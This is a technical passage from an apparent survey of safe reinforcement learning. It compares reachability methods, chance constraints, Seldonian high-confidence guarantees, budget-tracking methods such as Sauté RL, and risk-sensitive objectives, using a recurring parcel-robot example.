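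| Speed | Distances marked in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Shortest safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

At distance 5 and speed 3, the car will hit the wall even if it brakes as hard as possible. It moves to distance 2 and then to distance 0 without crashing, but its speed is then 1, so the next step takes it into the wall. A rule that checked only the next position would have allowed the first two moves.

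Control engineers usually compute a number for each state instead of a mark. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines it as the worst violation along the run under the policy that makes this worst violation as small as possible:

$$V(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The state is in the safe set exactly when $V(s) \le 0$. For the toy car, $h$ is minus the distance, and the state with distance 5 and speed 3 has a value of 1, since the car ends up one cell inside the wall. This method is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used approaches to constraints that must always hold.

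The classical computation needs a model of the world and a grid over all its states. With ten values per variable, a state with two variables needs a grid of 100 points. One simulated task that Ganai and colleagues use has 72 variables, so its grid would need $10^{72}$ points. Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid, but Yang and colleagues note that these approximations often lack formal guarantees and that methods for verifying them also scale poorly.

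### Learning to predict violations

A CMDP method learns to predict the sum of future costs, while reachability-based methods learn to predict whether a violation lies ahead or how bad the worst one will be. RCRL, for example, learns to predict the worst future violation. In states where the agent can stay safe, RCRL maximises reward subject to no violations, and in all other states it minimises the worst violation. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) switches between the same two objectives.

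Ganai and colleagues criticise this objective because only the largest violation counts. After a large violation, an agent can keep committing smaller ones without worsening its score. In a simple simulated system, an RCRL agent that started outside the safe set never returned to it, although it could have. Their method, RESPO, minimises the total cost when the agent is outside the safe set, and its agent did return.

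RESPO also replaces the worst violation with a probability. For a policy $\pi$, it estimates the chance $\phi^\pi(s)$ of ever reaching a violation from state $s$, which satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\left\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\ \mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\right\}.$$

The chance of a violation is 1 in a violating state and otherwise equals the average chance over the possible next states. With a limit of 1 per step, the parcel robot's chance of a violation is 0 on routes A and B and 0.01 on route C. Raising the cost of a fall from 100 to 1,000 leaves the chance on route C unchanged but increases the expected cost tenfold.

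In several simulated tasks, RESPO earned high reward with few violations. RCRL earned slightly more reward in a button-pressing task but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward in a drone-flying task but had several times as many violations.

In theory, a budget of zero gives a CMDP method the same goal. Ganai and colleagues prove that if costs are never negative, a policy with an expected total cost of zero almost surely has no violations. But when they gave PPO-Lagrangian a budget of zero, it had few violations and earned almost no reward. The multiplier falls only when the policy's cost is below the budget, which can't happen when the budget is zero, so the multiplier never came down and the penalty soon outweighed the reward.

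Hao and colleagues use a score between 0 and 1 that takes account of how large a violation is and how soon it comes. If $u(s)$ rates the present violation from 0 to 1, the score is

$$F(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,(1 - u(s))\,\mathbb{E}[F(s')].$$

When both the policy and the world are deterministic, $F(s)$ is zero exactly when no violation ever follows. A learned score is rarely exactly zero, so in practice the researchers treat small values as safe. But because of discounting, a violation that is certain to happen far in the future also gets a small score.

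The CCPO algorithm computes one change to the policy that would raise the return and another that would lower the risk score. If the two conflict, it removes the part of each that opposes the other, then combines them. With exact calculations and small enough steps, every such update improves both the return and the risk score. Training relies on estimates, so the guarantee does not fully hold in practice.

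The researchers first tested CCPO on emergency braking from 15 starting states. It stopped in time from all of them, and its driving cost averaged 1.05 per cent above the best possible. Constrained Policy Optimization also stopped in time from every state, but its driving cost was 39 per cent above the best possible. PPO-Lagrangian and two other CMDP methods crashed from at least one starting state.

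They then compared the methods on four simulated navigation tasks, where robots of different shapes must reach a goal without breaking safety constraints. Each entry below gives the violation rate per episode, followed by the return, late in training. FRI is an earlier method that also learns which states are safe, but from a yes-or-no record of violations.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
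|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.9%, 23.7 | 0.5%, 28.6 | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.5%, 13.9 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 26.1%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5%, 19.3 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 17.6%, 3.3 |
| FRI | 4.8%, 18.1 | 6.6%, 30.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

The gap on CarGoal is very large, partly because the methods have different goals. A policy can have violations in half its episodes and still meet a positive budget for average cost, so this measure favours methods built to prevent violations. FRI's result on RacecarGoal shows that aiming for the safe set is not enough either. Even CCPO's best violation rate, 0.3 per cent, does not satisfy a constraint that must hold at every step of every run.

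### The price of strictness

Safer policies can earn less reward, but they do not always. On RacecarGoal, CCPO's return was about a fifth lower than that of Constrained Policy Optimization, which had nearly six times CCPO's violation rate. The parcel robot loses 1.9 of its 9.9 expected return under a limit of 1 per step, and 3.9 under a limit of 0. On CarGoal, however, CCPO had a higher return and fewer violations than both CMDP methods in the table.

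A more basic difficulty is that a strict limit may be impossible to meet. Ganai and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, to the movements of a simulated drone. Suppose a drone hovers 10 centimetres from a wall and each step shifts it by a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The chance that the next error carries it into the wall is less than 1 in $10^{23}$, but not zero. No position in a room of finite size is therefore almost surely safe, so the safe set is empty. If the flight never ends, the drone will almost surely hit a wall eventually.

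Designers can restore a safe set by assuming a maximum disturbance, such as the strongest gust the drone will ever meet. The guarantee fails if a stronger gust arrives. Ganai and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a violation, because they consider a yes-or-no safe set too conservative for a random world. An almost-sure limit, which requires safety with probability 1 at every step, forbids tiny risks as well as large ones. If each of the robot's three routes carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a fall, the limit would forbid all three, just as it would forbid a route on which the robot fell half the time.

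## Limits on the probability of a violation

A chance constraint sets the highest acceptable probability of a violation instead of forbidding every risk. Space missions already use such limits. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91 per cent for Spirit and 96 per cent for Opportunity. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) gives this example and adds that those responsible for a mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure, not an arbitrary penalty for failing.

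### Each step or the whole run

A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step separately:

$$\Pr(c_t > w) \le \delta \quad \text{for every step } t.$$

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the run contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr(c_t > w \text{ for at least one } t) \le \Delta.$$

Even if the probability of a violation at each step is only 0.001, the probability of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. To keep that probability at 1 per cent, the designer would need a per-step probability of about 0.00001.

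If violations at different steps are not independent, we can infer very little about a run from the per-step probability. Suppose a hidden fault makes one run in a thousand break the limit at every step, and no other run breaks it. The probability of a violation is then 0.001 both per step and per run. Now suppose every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one violation, at a uniformly random step. The per-step probability is still 0.001, but the probability of a violation during the run is 1.

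A chance constraint can also apply to the total cost of a run, as in $\Pr(\sum_t c_t > d) \le \delta$. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list this kind separately from the per-step kind. It requires the agent to track its past costs, as an anytime constraint does. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) therefore lets the policy depend on information about the run as well as the current state.

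Suppose the parcel robot's probability of falling may be at most 0.005 per crossing, and bumps do not count. Route C has a fall probability of 0.01, so the best single route allowed is B, with a return of 8. If the robot may randomise, it can take route C on half of its crossings, which brings its fall probability to the limit, and route B on the other half, because B has a higher return than A. Its expected return is then 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9.9 = 8.95.

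With the expected-cost budget of 0.5, the robot mixed routes A and C for a return of 7.95, because bumps also used up the budget. With a chance constraint, the designer does not have to decide how many bumps are as bad as one fall. But a chance constraint does not account for severity, unlike an average over the worst runs. If bumps counted as violations, one bump would count the same as one fall.

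The cap also applies only to a single crossing. If somebody replaces the robot after every fall, the probability of at least one fall in 1,000 crossings is over 99 per cent.

### The union bound

Joint chance constraints are hard to handle directly because the probability of at least one violation is not a sum over steps. A violation at step 900 makes no difference if there was already one at step 20. The standard methods for CMDPs therefore do not apply, and Wachi and colleagues note that most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions.

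Ono and colleagues replace the probability with a sum. Let $I_t$ be 1 if there is a violation at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \le \sum_t \Pr(I_t = 1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t I_t\right].$$

By the union bound, or Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation in a run is at most the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. The sum counts a run with three violations three times, while the probability counts it once. The sum equals the expected number of violations, because the average of a variable that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. A policy with at most $\Delta$ expected violations per run therefore satisfies the joint constraint. The expected number of violations is an ordinary expected total cost, so the new problem is a CMDP with a budget of $\Delta$. The algorithm searches for the right multiplier and typically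 finds it within 10 to 30 rounds.

If violations are rare and independent, the approximation loses little. The gap is of order $\Delta^2$, which for a cap of 1 per cent comes to about 0.005 percentage points. Ono and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle steering between obstacles for 50 steps, with 10,000 runs for each cap:

| Cap on the probability of a violation | Expected violations per run | Runs with a violation |
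|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0870 | 8.05% |
| 1% | 0.0095 | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.06% |

The last figure represents only six runs, so it is a rough estimate.

The union bound is too cautious when violations come in clusters. Suppose a robot has a 1-in-1,000 chance of straying into a forbidden area, where it then stays for 100 steps. Its expected number of violations is 0.1, so it fails a 1 per cent cap under this bound, although its true probability of a violation is 0.1 per cent. The bound is also loose when small risks add up over a long run. For the 1,000 independent steps above, it gives 100 per cent, but the true probability is 63 per cent. If the run never ends, the sum may be infinite. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that researchers have paid much less attention to joint constraints in that setting.

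Some of the allowance can also go unused because the best policy changes abruptly as the multiplier falls. In a simulated Mars landing with a cap of 0.1 per cent, the algorithm chose a policy with a risk of only 0.016 per cent. Lowering the multiplier moved the best landing target straight to a riskier site. A policy that sometimes aimed for the riskier site could have used the rest of the allowance, as the parcel robot does with route C.

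### When expected cost equals failure probability

Clustering is not a problem if a failure ends the run. Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process*, study a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle to recharge before its battery runs out. Entering the out-of-charge state costs 1, every other transition costs 0, and there is no discounting. The drone can enter that state only once, so the total cost of a run is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not:

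$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] = 1 \cdot \Pr(\text{failure}) + 0 \cdot \Pr(\text{no failure}) = \Pr(\text{failure}).$$

A cap of $\delta$ on the probability of failure is then the same constraint as a budget of $\delta$ on expected total cost. Shi and colleagues solve the problem exactly with a linear program, which may return a randomised policy. The parcel robot's cap of 0.005 is likewise a CMDP budget of 0.005, with a cost of 1 for a fall and 0 for a bump.

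If the run continues after a violation, designers can add a yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether a violation has happened, and count only the first one. This at most doubles the number of states, and it is one of several ways to rewrite one constraint as another.

Discounting breaks the equivalence, because a late failure then adds much less than 1 to the total.

### Failing on purpose

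A chance constraint limits how often runs fail, but an agent can still benefit from the failures that occur. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that violate constraints because failing lowers their operating cost. In one simulated environment, a standard controller had to keep its average operating cost low. That cost was 16.38 on safe runs and 0.96 on unsafe ones, so failures improved the average. The overall average of 9.84 implies that about 42 per cent of runs were unsafe.

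The paper's alternative optimises performance only over the runs that satisfy the constraint, so the controller gains nothing by violating it. In the same environment, the operating cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while that of safe runs barely changed. The parcel robot has no incentive to fall, since a fall earns it nothing. But if falling down the stairwell delivered parcels faster, the robot would fall as often as the constraint allowed.

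### Confidence that a policy meets its constraint

So far the probabilities have been known. Route C's fall probability of 0.01 describes how often the robot actually falls on that route. Designers who have watched only a few hundred crossings do not know that number. When they call a policy safe "with high probability", they may mean that they are confident, given their data, that it meets its constraint.

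Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, define a class of algorithms by this kind of confidence. They call them Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. If $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour, with values above zero being unacceptable, a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

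$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The data are the only source of randomness in this formula. For any given policy, $g$ is a fixed number, which may be an average or a probability over runs. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most 5 per cent of the datasets the designers might have collected would lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable policy.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

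1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate policy that promises good performance and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The test needs separate data because the search in step 2 favours policies that looked safe partly by luck. "No Solution Found" may mean that no policy can meet the constraint, or that there is too little data to tell. According to the UMass website *AI Safety*, the researchers do not ask for certainty because an algorithm that needed it could never act.

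Suppose the parcel robot's designers want 95 per cent confidence that it falls on at most 2 per cent of crossings, so $g$ is the fall probability minus 0.02. The candidate is route C, and the test data contain 300 crossings with 3 falls. A common bound, based on Student's t-test, is

$$U = \bar{z} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average of the $m$ results, $s$ is their standard deviation, and $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a number from a standard statistical table. The verdict depends on the choice of bound:

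| Method | Upper bound on the fall probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 1.95% | Return route C |
| Exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes | 2.6% | No Solution Found |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 8.1% | No Solution Found |

The t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation with only three falls. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like this one. Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the results are independent and lie within a known range, but it needs far more data. At the same rate of falls, certifying route C would take about 15,000 crossings and wreck about 150 robots.

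### What a certificate permits

If the designers collect enough data, route C can pass, since its true fall probability is 1 per cent. They can then be 95 per cent confident that it meets its constraint, but about ten in every 1,000 crossings will still end in a fall. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent would not prevent any of those falls, because the constraint allows them.

The remaining 5 per cent is the risk that the dataset leads the algorithm to return a policy that falls more than 2 per cent of the time. The guarantee does not limit how often such a policy falls. In the worst case it always falls, so the guarantee allows an overall fall probability of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9 per cent.

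Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule for how much insulin to inject before a meal, under the constraint that a new rule must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than the initial rule did. It met the constraint in all 200 trials and could improve on the initial rule after one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its reward penalised such episodes. Because the constraint is relative to the initial rule, a rule that meets it can still cause as much dangerously low blood sugar as before.

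*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies a Seldonian test to a language model's average harmfulness, as scored by a learned cost model. With $\delta = 0.1$, none of 30 trials returned a model that broke the constraint. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. In the paper's comparisons with Safe RLHF, the cost model still classed 1 to 3 per cent of responses from the models trained with the new method as harmful, which a limit on the average permits. The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test data.

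Other researchers have extended high-confidence guarantees to new settings. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies them to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) train an agent using a fixed dataset and a list of safe and unsafe states. A shield restricts the agent to actions that can be shown to be safe, and the method guarantees a safe policy with high probability. The shield improved both average and worst-case performance, especially when data were scarce.

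*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead guarantees that the expected loss, averaged over possible datasets and deployment outcomes, stays within a chosen tolerance. Neither guarantee implies the other. A procedure with an overall fall probability of 6.9 per cent can satisfy the Seldonian requirement above, but it exceeds a 2 per cent tolerance on the average. If a procedure returns policies with fall probabilities of 1 and 3 per cent equally often, it meets that tolerance, but half of its policies break the 2 per cent limit.

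Their method can also use a policy that would fail a Seldonian test. It starts with a known safe policy and an untested one, and caps how much more likely any action can be than under the safe policy. Data from the safe policy determine how loose the cap can be. As the cap loosens, the agent can move from staying close to its old behaviour to acting almost entirely on the untested policy. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate caution sometimes improved the results because the agent wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not work.

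## Which constraints can be rewritten as others

When the first failure ends the run, a chance constraint is the same as a CMDP budget, so an algorithm written for CMDPs can solve it. Wachi and colleagues looked for similar rewritings among seven common constraints. In the table, $U$ is a set of unsafe states, $w_t$ is the limit at step $t$, and costs are never negative.

| Constraint | Formula |
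|---|---|
| Expected budget (the CMDP) | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[s_t \in U]\right] \le d$ |
| Joint chance constraint | $\Pr(s_t \in U \text{ for at least one } t) \le \Delta$ |
| Expected step limits | $\mathbb{E}[c_t] \le w_t$ for every $t$ |
| Almost-sure budget | $\Pr\left(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d\right) = 1$ |
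| Almost-sure fixed limit | $\Pr(c_t \le w) = 1$ for every $t$ |
| Almost-sure varying limits | $\Pr(c_t \le w_t) = 1$ for every $t$ |

The survey defines three relations by comparing the policies that each constraint allows:

- One kind of constraint can be *transformed* into another if, for every constraint of the first kind, some constraint of the second kind allows exactly the same policies.
- A kind of constraint is *more general* than several others if each of them can be transformed into it.
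- One constraint is a *cautious approximation* of another if it allows only policies that the other allows, and possibly fewer.

A limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states becomes an expected budget if each unsafe state has a cost of 1. The union bound gives a cautious approximation of the joint chance constraint. A cautious approximation doesn't have to be close, so even a constraint that no policy can meet would qualify.

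### The remaining budget

Converting a budget into a limit on each step requires a record of past costs. Before step $t$, the unspent part of the budget is

$$d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k.$$

A cost at step $t$ will use up only $\gamma^t c_t$ of this. Dividing by $\gamma^t$ puts the remainder on the same scale as the next cost:

$$z_t = \gamma^{-t}\left(d - \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k\right).$$

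Moving forward one step subtracts one more cost and divides by $\gamma$ once more, so

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The agent can therefore update $z_t$ without remembering the individual costs. A run is within budget if $z$ is at least zero after the last step. Because costs are never negative, $z$ cannot recover once it falls below zero, so checking it at the end is equivalent to checking it at every step:

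$$\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \le d \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad c_t \le z_t \ \text{ for every } t.$$

The budget has become a limit at each step, equal to whatever is left.

Suppose the budget is 3, the first three costs are 1, 0 and 2, and there is no discounting. The remaining budget drops to 2, stays at 2, and then drops to 0. The run is still within its budget, but any further cost would exceed it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same costs would leave 0.52 for the next step, because the third cost counts for only 81 per cent of its size.

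The conversion fails if costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, because a run can then exceed its budget partway through and still end within it.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the remaining budget to enforce an almost-sure budget. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented". The method makes two changes to the decision problem:

1. It adds $z_t$ to the state, so the policy can depend on how much budget is left.
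2. It replaces the reward with an infinite penalty whenever $z_t$ is below zero.

If an optimal policy for the new problem avoids the infinite penalty, it stays within budget almost surely and earns the most reward of any policy that does. The new problem has no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve it.

A computer cannot train on infinite penalties, so the practical version uses a large number $n$ instead. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the exact problem as $n$ grows. For any particular $n$, however, the best policy may still risk breaking the budget. With an anytime budget of 1, the parcel robot should take route A, for a return of 6. If breaking the budget incurs a single penalty of $n$, route C is worth $9.9 - 0.01n$, which is more than 6 whenever $n$ is below 390. If the chance of a fall were one in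 a million, $n$ would have to be about 4 million to make route A the better choice.

In a double-pendulum balancing task, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs, but raising it to 10,000 or more increased that number. The researchers attribute the increase to numerical problems in training, since ordinary costs in the task were between 0 and 1.

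In the main experiment, a simulated pendulum had to swing upright while limiting its time at certain angles. The researchers added the remaining budget to three standard algorithms, trained each five times, and tested every resulting policy on 100 runs. All their test runs stayed within the budget of 30, while the Lagrangian versions of the same algorithms and Constrained Policy Optimization each had some runs over budget. Even if we treat 500 runs without a violation as independent trials of one policy, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its violation rate is below about 0.6 per cent.

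Training figures from a harder navigation task, with a budget of 20, show that an average can be far from what happens in individual runs. TRPO is a standard algorithm that, like PPO, keeps each change to the policy small.

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile of cost | 99th percentile of cost | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 16.18 | 52.00 | 55.08 | 2.89 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.21 | 52.00 | 55.05 | 2.96 |
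| Constrained Policy Optimization | 17.92 | 52.00 | 58.04 | 2.93 |
| Sauté TRPO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.77 |

TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization both met the budget on average, yet at least a tenth of their runs had a cost of 52 or more. The comparison favors Sauté because the budget was roughly the average cost of the unconstrained learner, so methods that limit only the average had almost nothing to correct. A few of Sauté TRPO's test runs in this task also exceeded the budget.

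Removing $z_t$ from the state while keeping the penalty made the policy too cautious in the double-pendulum task. It left much of its budget unused and performed far worse. The change made little difference in the single-pendulum task, where all test runs started from nearly the same position. The remaining budget was therefore similar across runs at any given step, so observing it mattered less.

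### Two theorems and two doorways

Wachi and colleagues state two main theorems about which constraints are more general:

- Expected step limits are more general than expected budgets and limits on expected visits to unsafe states.
- Almost-sure varying limits are more general than almost-sure budgets and almost-sure fixed limits.

A fixed limit is a special case of a varying limit, with the same value at every step. For budgets, the proofs base the limit at step $t$ on the remaining budget $z_t$, using $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$ in the expected case and $z_t$ itself in the almost-sure case. But the survey defines the limits $w_t$ as numbers fixed in advance, whereas $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$ depends on the policy that the limit is meant to constrain, and $z_t$ depends on what has already happened in the run.

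Suppose the parcel robot has to pass two doorways. At each one, it can squeeze through with a bump, at a cost of 1, or take a detour at no cost. An almost-sure budget of 1 allows it to bump at either doorway but not both.

Fixed limits cannot reproduce this rule. The limit at each doorway must allow a bump, since the robot may take the detour at the other. A robot that bumps at both doorways therefore meets both limits, although its total cost is 2. Redefining the cost doesn't help, because each limit still applies to only one doorway.

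The same argument applies to an expected budget of 1. If the robot bumps at the first doorway with probability $p_1$ and at the second with probability $p_2$, the budget requires $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$. The survey's conversion sets the second limit to $1 - p_1$. The resulting constraint, $p_2 \le 1 - p_1$, is correct, but it is the original inequality rearranged. Because $p_1$ depends on the policy, an algorithm that requires fixed limits before it chooses a policy cannot use this constraint.

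The theorems therefore hold for budgets only if the limits can depend on the policy or the history. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) allows this in the almost-sure case, because the agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. The limit at the second doorway can then be 1 or 0, depending on what happened at the first. Expected budgets have no equivalent solution, because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z_t]$ is an average over all runs, which the agent cannot observe during a single run.

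Fixed limits can still approximate a budget cautiously. If their discounted sum is no more than the budget, any policy that meets the limits also meets the budget. In the doorway example, the designer could set limits of 1 and 0, but the robot would then have to detour at the second doorway even if it had already detoured at the first. Similarly, a limit of 0.02 per cent at each step could replace a joint chance constraint of 1 per cent over 50 steps.

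*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a cap on the probability of an unsafe run with a cautious constraint on expected total cost, and concludes that "the two formulations are not equivalent".

### What a larger state repairs

Adding $z_t$ to the state removes the problem with almost-sure budgets. The robot can now act differently at the second doorway depending on whether it has one bump left or none, because these are different states. Designers can then turn the almost-sure budget into an almost-sure fixed limit in the larger problem by defining a new cost that is 1 if $c_t$ exceeds $z_t$ and 0 otherwise, and giving it a fixed limit of 0.

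McMahan and Zhu also track past costs in the state, but they remove unsafe actions instead of penalising them, so there is no penalty to tune. In each state, the agent may take only actions that are certain not to push the total cost over budget. They also prove that some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomised one without costing more, whereas a budget on expected cost may require a randomised policy.

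A larger state does not ensure that a safe action exists. The robot may have one bump left when two are unavoidable further along its route. It has to learn which states lead to such dead ends, and it may enter some of them while learning. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training. Wachi and colleagues (2023) avoid dead ends by assuming an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state whenever it can't find a safe enough action. They note that this may be too expensive in hazardous or remote places, where a person would have to intervene.

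For an expected budget, simply tracking the remaining amount can fail in a random world. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, allow an action only if the lowest expected cost that can follow it fits within the current budget. After an unlucky step, even the safest action may not fit. They therefore update the budget differently:

$$\text{new budget} = V_c^*(s') + \frac{\text{old budget} - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

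Here $V_c^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost achievable from the next state, and $Q_c^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected cost achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The next state's budget is $V_c^*(s')$ plus any slack from the previous step. Every policy that follows this rule meets the original expected budget, but the rule may exclude some policies that would also meet it. In a small grid world, the method earned slightly less reward than the exact optimum, and the gap closed as the agent's movements became more predictable.

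In the version of route C where the robot cannot turn back, the floor is wet on one crossing in a hundred. With no discounting, the expected cost of entering the route is 1, which uses the whole budget of 1. The rule then sets the new budget to 0 if the floor is dry and to 100, the cost of the fall, if it is wet. The average is still 1, as the CMDP requires, but the rule has raised the budget a hundredfold when the robot is about to be destroyed.

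An extra state variable can support different guarantees, depending on how the method uses it. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) track accumulated violations in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, but their penalty stays bounded at each step, whereas Sauté's is infinite in theory. They aim for total violation to grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps, which makes the average violation per step approach zero but still allows a single large violation.

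One algorithm can also handle several constraints without making them equivalent, so the designer still has to choose which one the policy should meet. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds near-optimal deterministic policies under expected, almost-sure and anytime constraints. The algorithm relies on the fact that, for all three, the cost of a policy can be calculated recursively over time and states.

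### From an average to every run

If every run stays within a budget, so does the average. The reverse is not always true, as in route C, but an expected budget does limit how often large costs can occur. If costs are never negative and the expected total is at most $d$, then by Markov's inequality the probability that a run costs $k$ or more is at most $d/k$. With an expected budget of 1, at most 1 per cent of runs can cost 100 or more, and route C reaches that maximum.

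A smaller budget makes such runs rarer without ruling them out. With an expected budget of 0.01, the robot would take route C on 1 per cent of crossings and fall on one in 10,000 crossings. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy optimal for an expected budget can exceed an anytime budget by any amount. They also prove that tightening the expected budget until the policy meets the anytime budget can sacrifice an arbitrarily large share of the achievable reward. The exception is an expected budget of zero, which Ganai and colleagues proved rules out any violation with probability 1.

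None of these theorems turns a positive expected budget into an almost-sure guarantee on the cost of each run. One result in the 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues converts a limit on expected visits to unsafe states into almost-sure varying limits, but the proof redefines the cost at each step as the probability, under the current policy, of being in an unsafe state at that step. This probability is the same on every run, so "almost surely" adds nothing to the requirement that it stay within a limit. If the bottom of the stairwell is the unsafe state, route C has a cost of 0.01 at the step where the robot might fall, and it meets a limit of 0.01 on every crossing, even if the robot falls and is destroyed.

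## Objectives that penalise risk

Under a constraint, the agent maximises expected return among the policies that satisfy it. A risk-sensitive objective replaces expected return with a score that is lower when returns vary widely or when the bad ones are very bad, without ruling out any policy. Designers choose how much average return the agent should give up for a given reduction in risk.

A risk-sensitive objective does not rule out any policy. Suppose the building's manager closes routes A and B. Under a limit of 1 per step, the parcel robot then has no feasible policy, so the designers learn that it should not cross at all. Under any risk-sensitive objective, the robot takes route C because it is the only route left.

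Sign conventions differ between papers, and sometimes within one. García and Fernández define risk-sensitive objectives so that a positive parameter means risk aversion, but in their formula for exponential utility, a negative parameter does. Other papers use costs, so higher values are worse. In the formulas below, $G$ is the return, higher returns are better, and larger positive values of $\kappa$ and $\beta$ mean more risk aversion.

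### Variance and exponential utility

The oldest of these objectives subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(G).$$

The mean-variance objective, which Harry Markowitz used in 1952 to choose investments, is the expected return minus κ times the variance. Routes A and B each give a fixed return, so their variance is zero. Route C has a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 × 10² = 0.99 and a score of 9.9 − 0.99κ. The robot therefore chooses route C unless κ exceeds about 1.92, in which case route B scores higher.

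Variance is a flawed measure of danger because it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. A fourth route that returns 8 on 99 crossings out of 100 and 18 on the remaining one is never worse than route B. But its mean is 8.1 and its variance is 0.99, so with κ = 1 it scores 7.11 and the robot rejects it. García and Fernández add that variance can understate rare, severe events and that finding the policy with the best score is NP-hard in general. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) explains that manufacturers still prefer the objective because their engineers already think of quality in terms of how much a process varies.

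Exponential utility gives low returns much more weight than high ones. In the form used by *Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning in Continuous Time with Application to Dynamic Portfolio Selection* (2025), it is

$$U_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta G}\right].$$

The term $e^{-\beta G}$ grows quickly as the return falls, so bad runs dominate the average. The logarithm converts the average back into units of return, so a guaranteed return of 8 is worth exactly 8.

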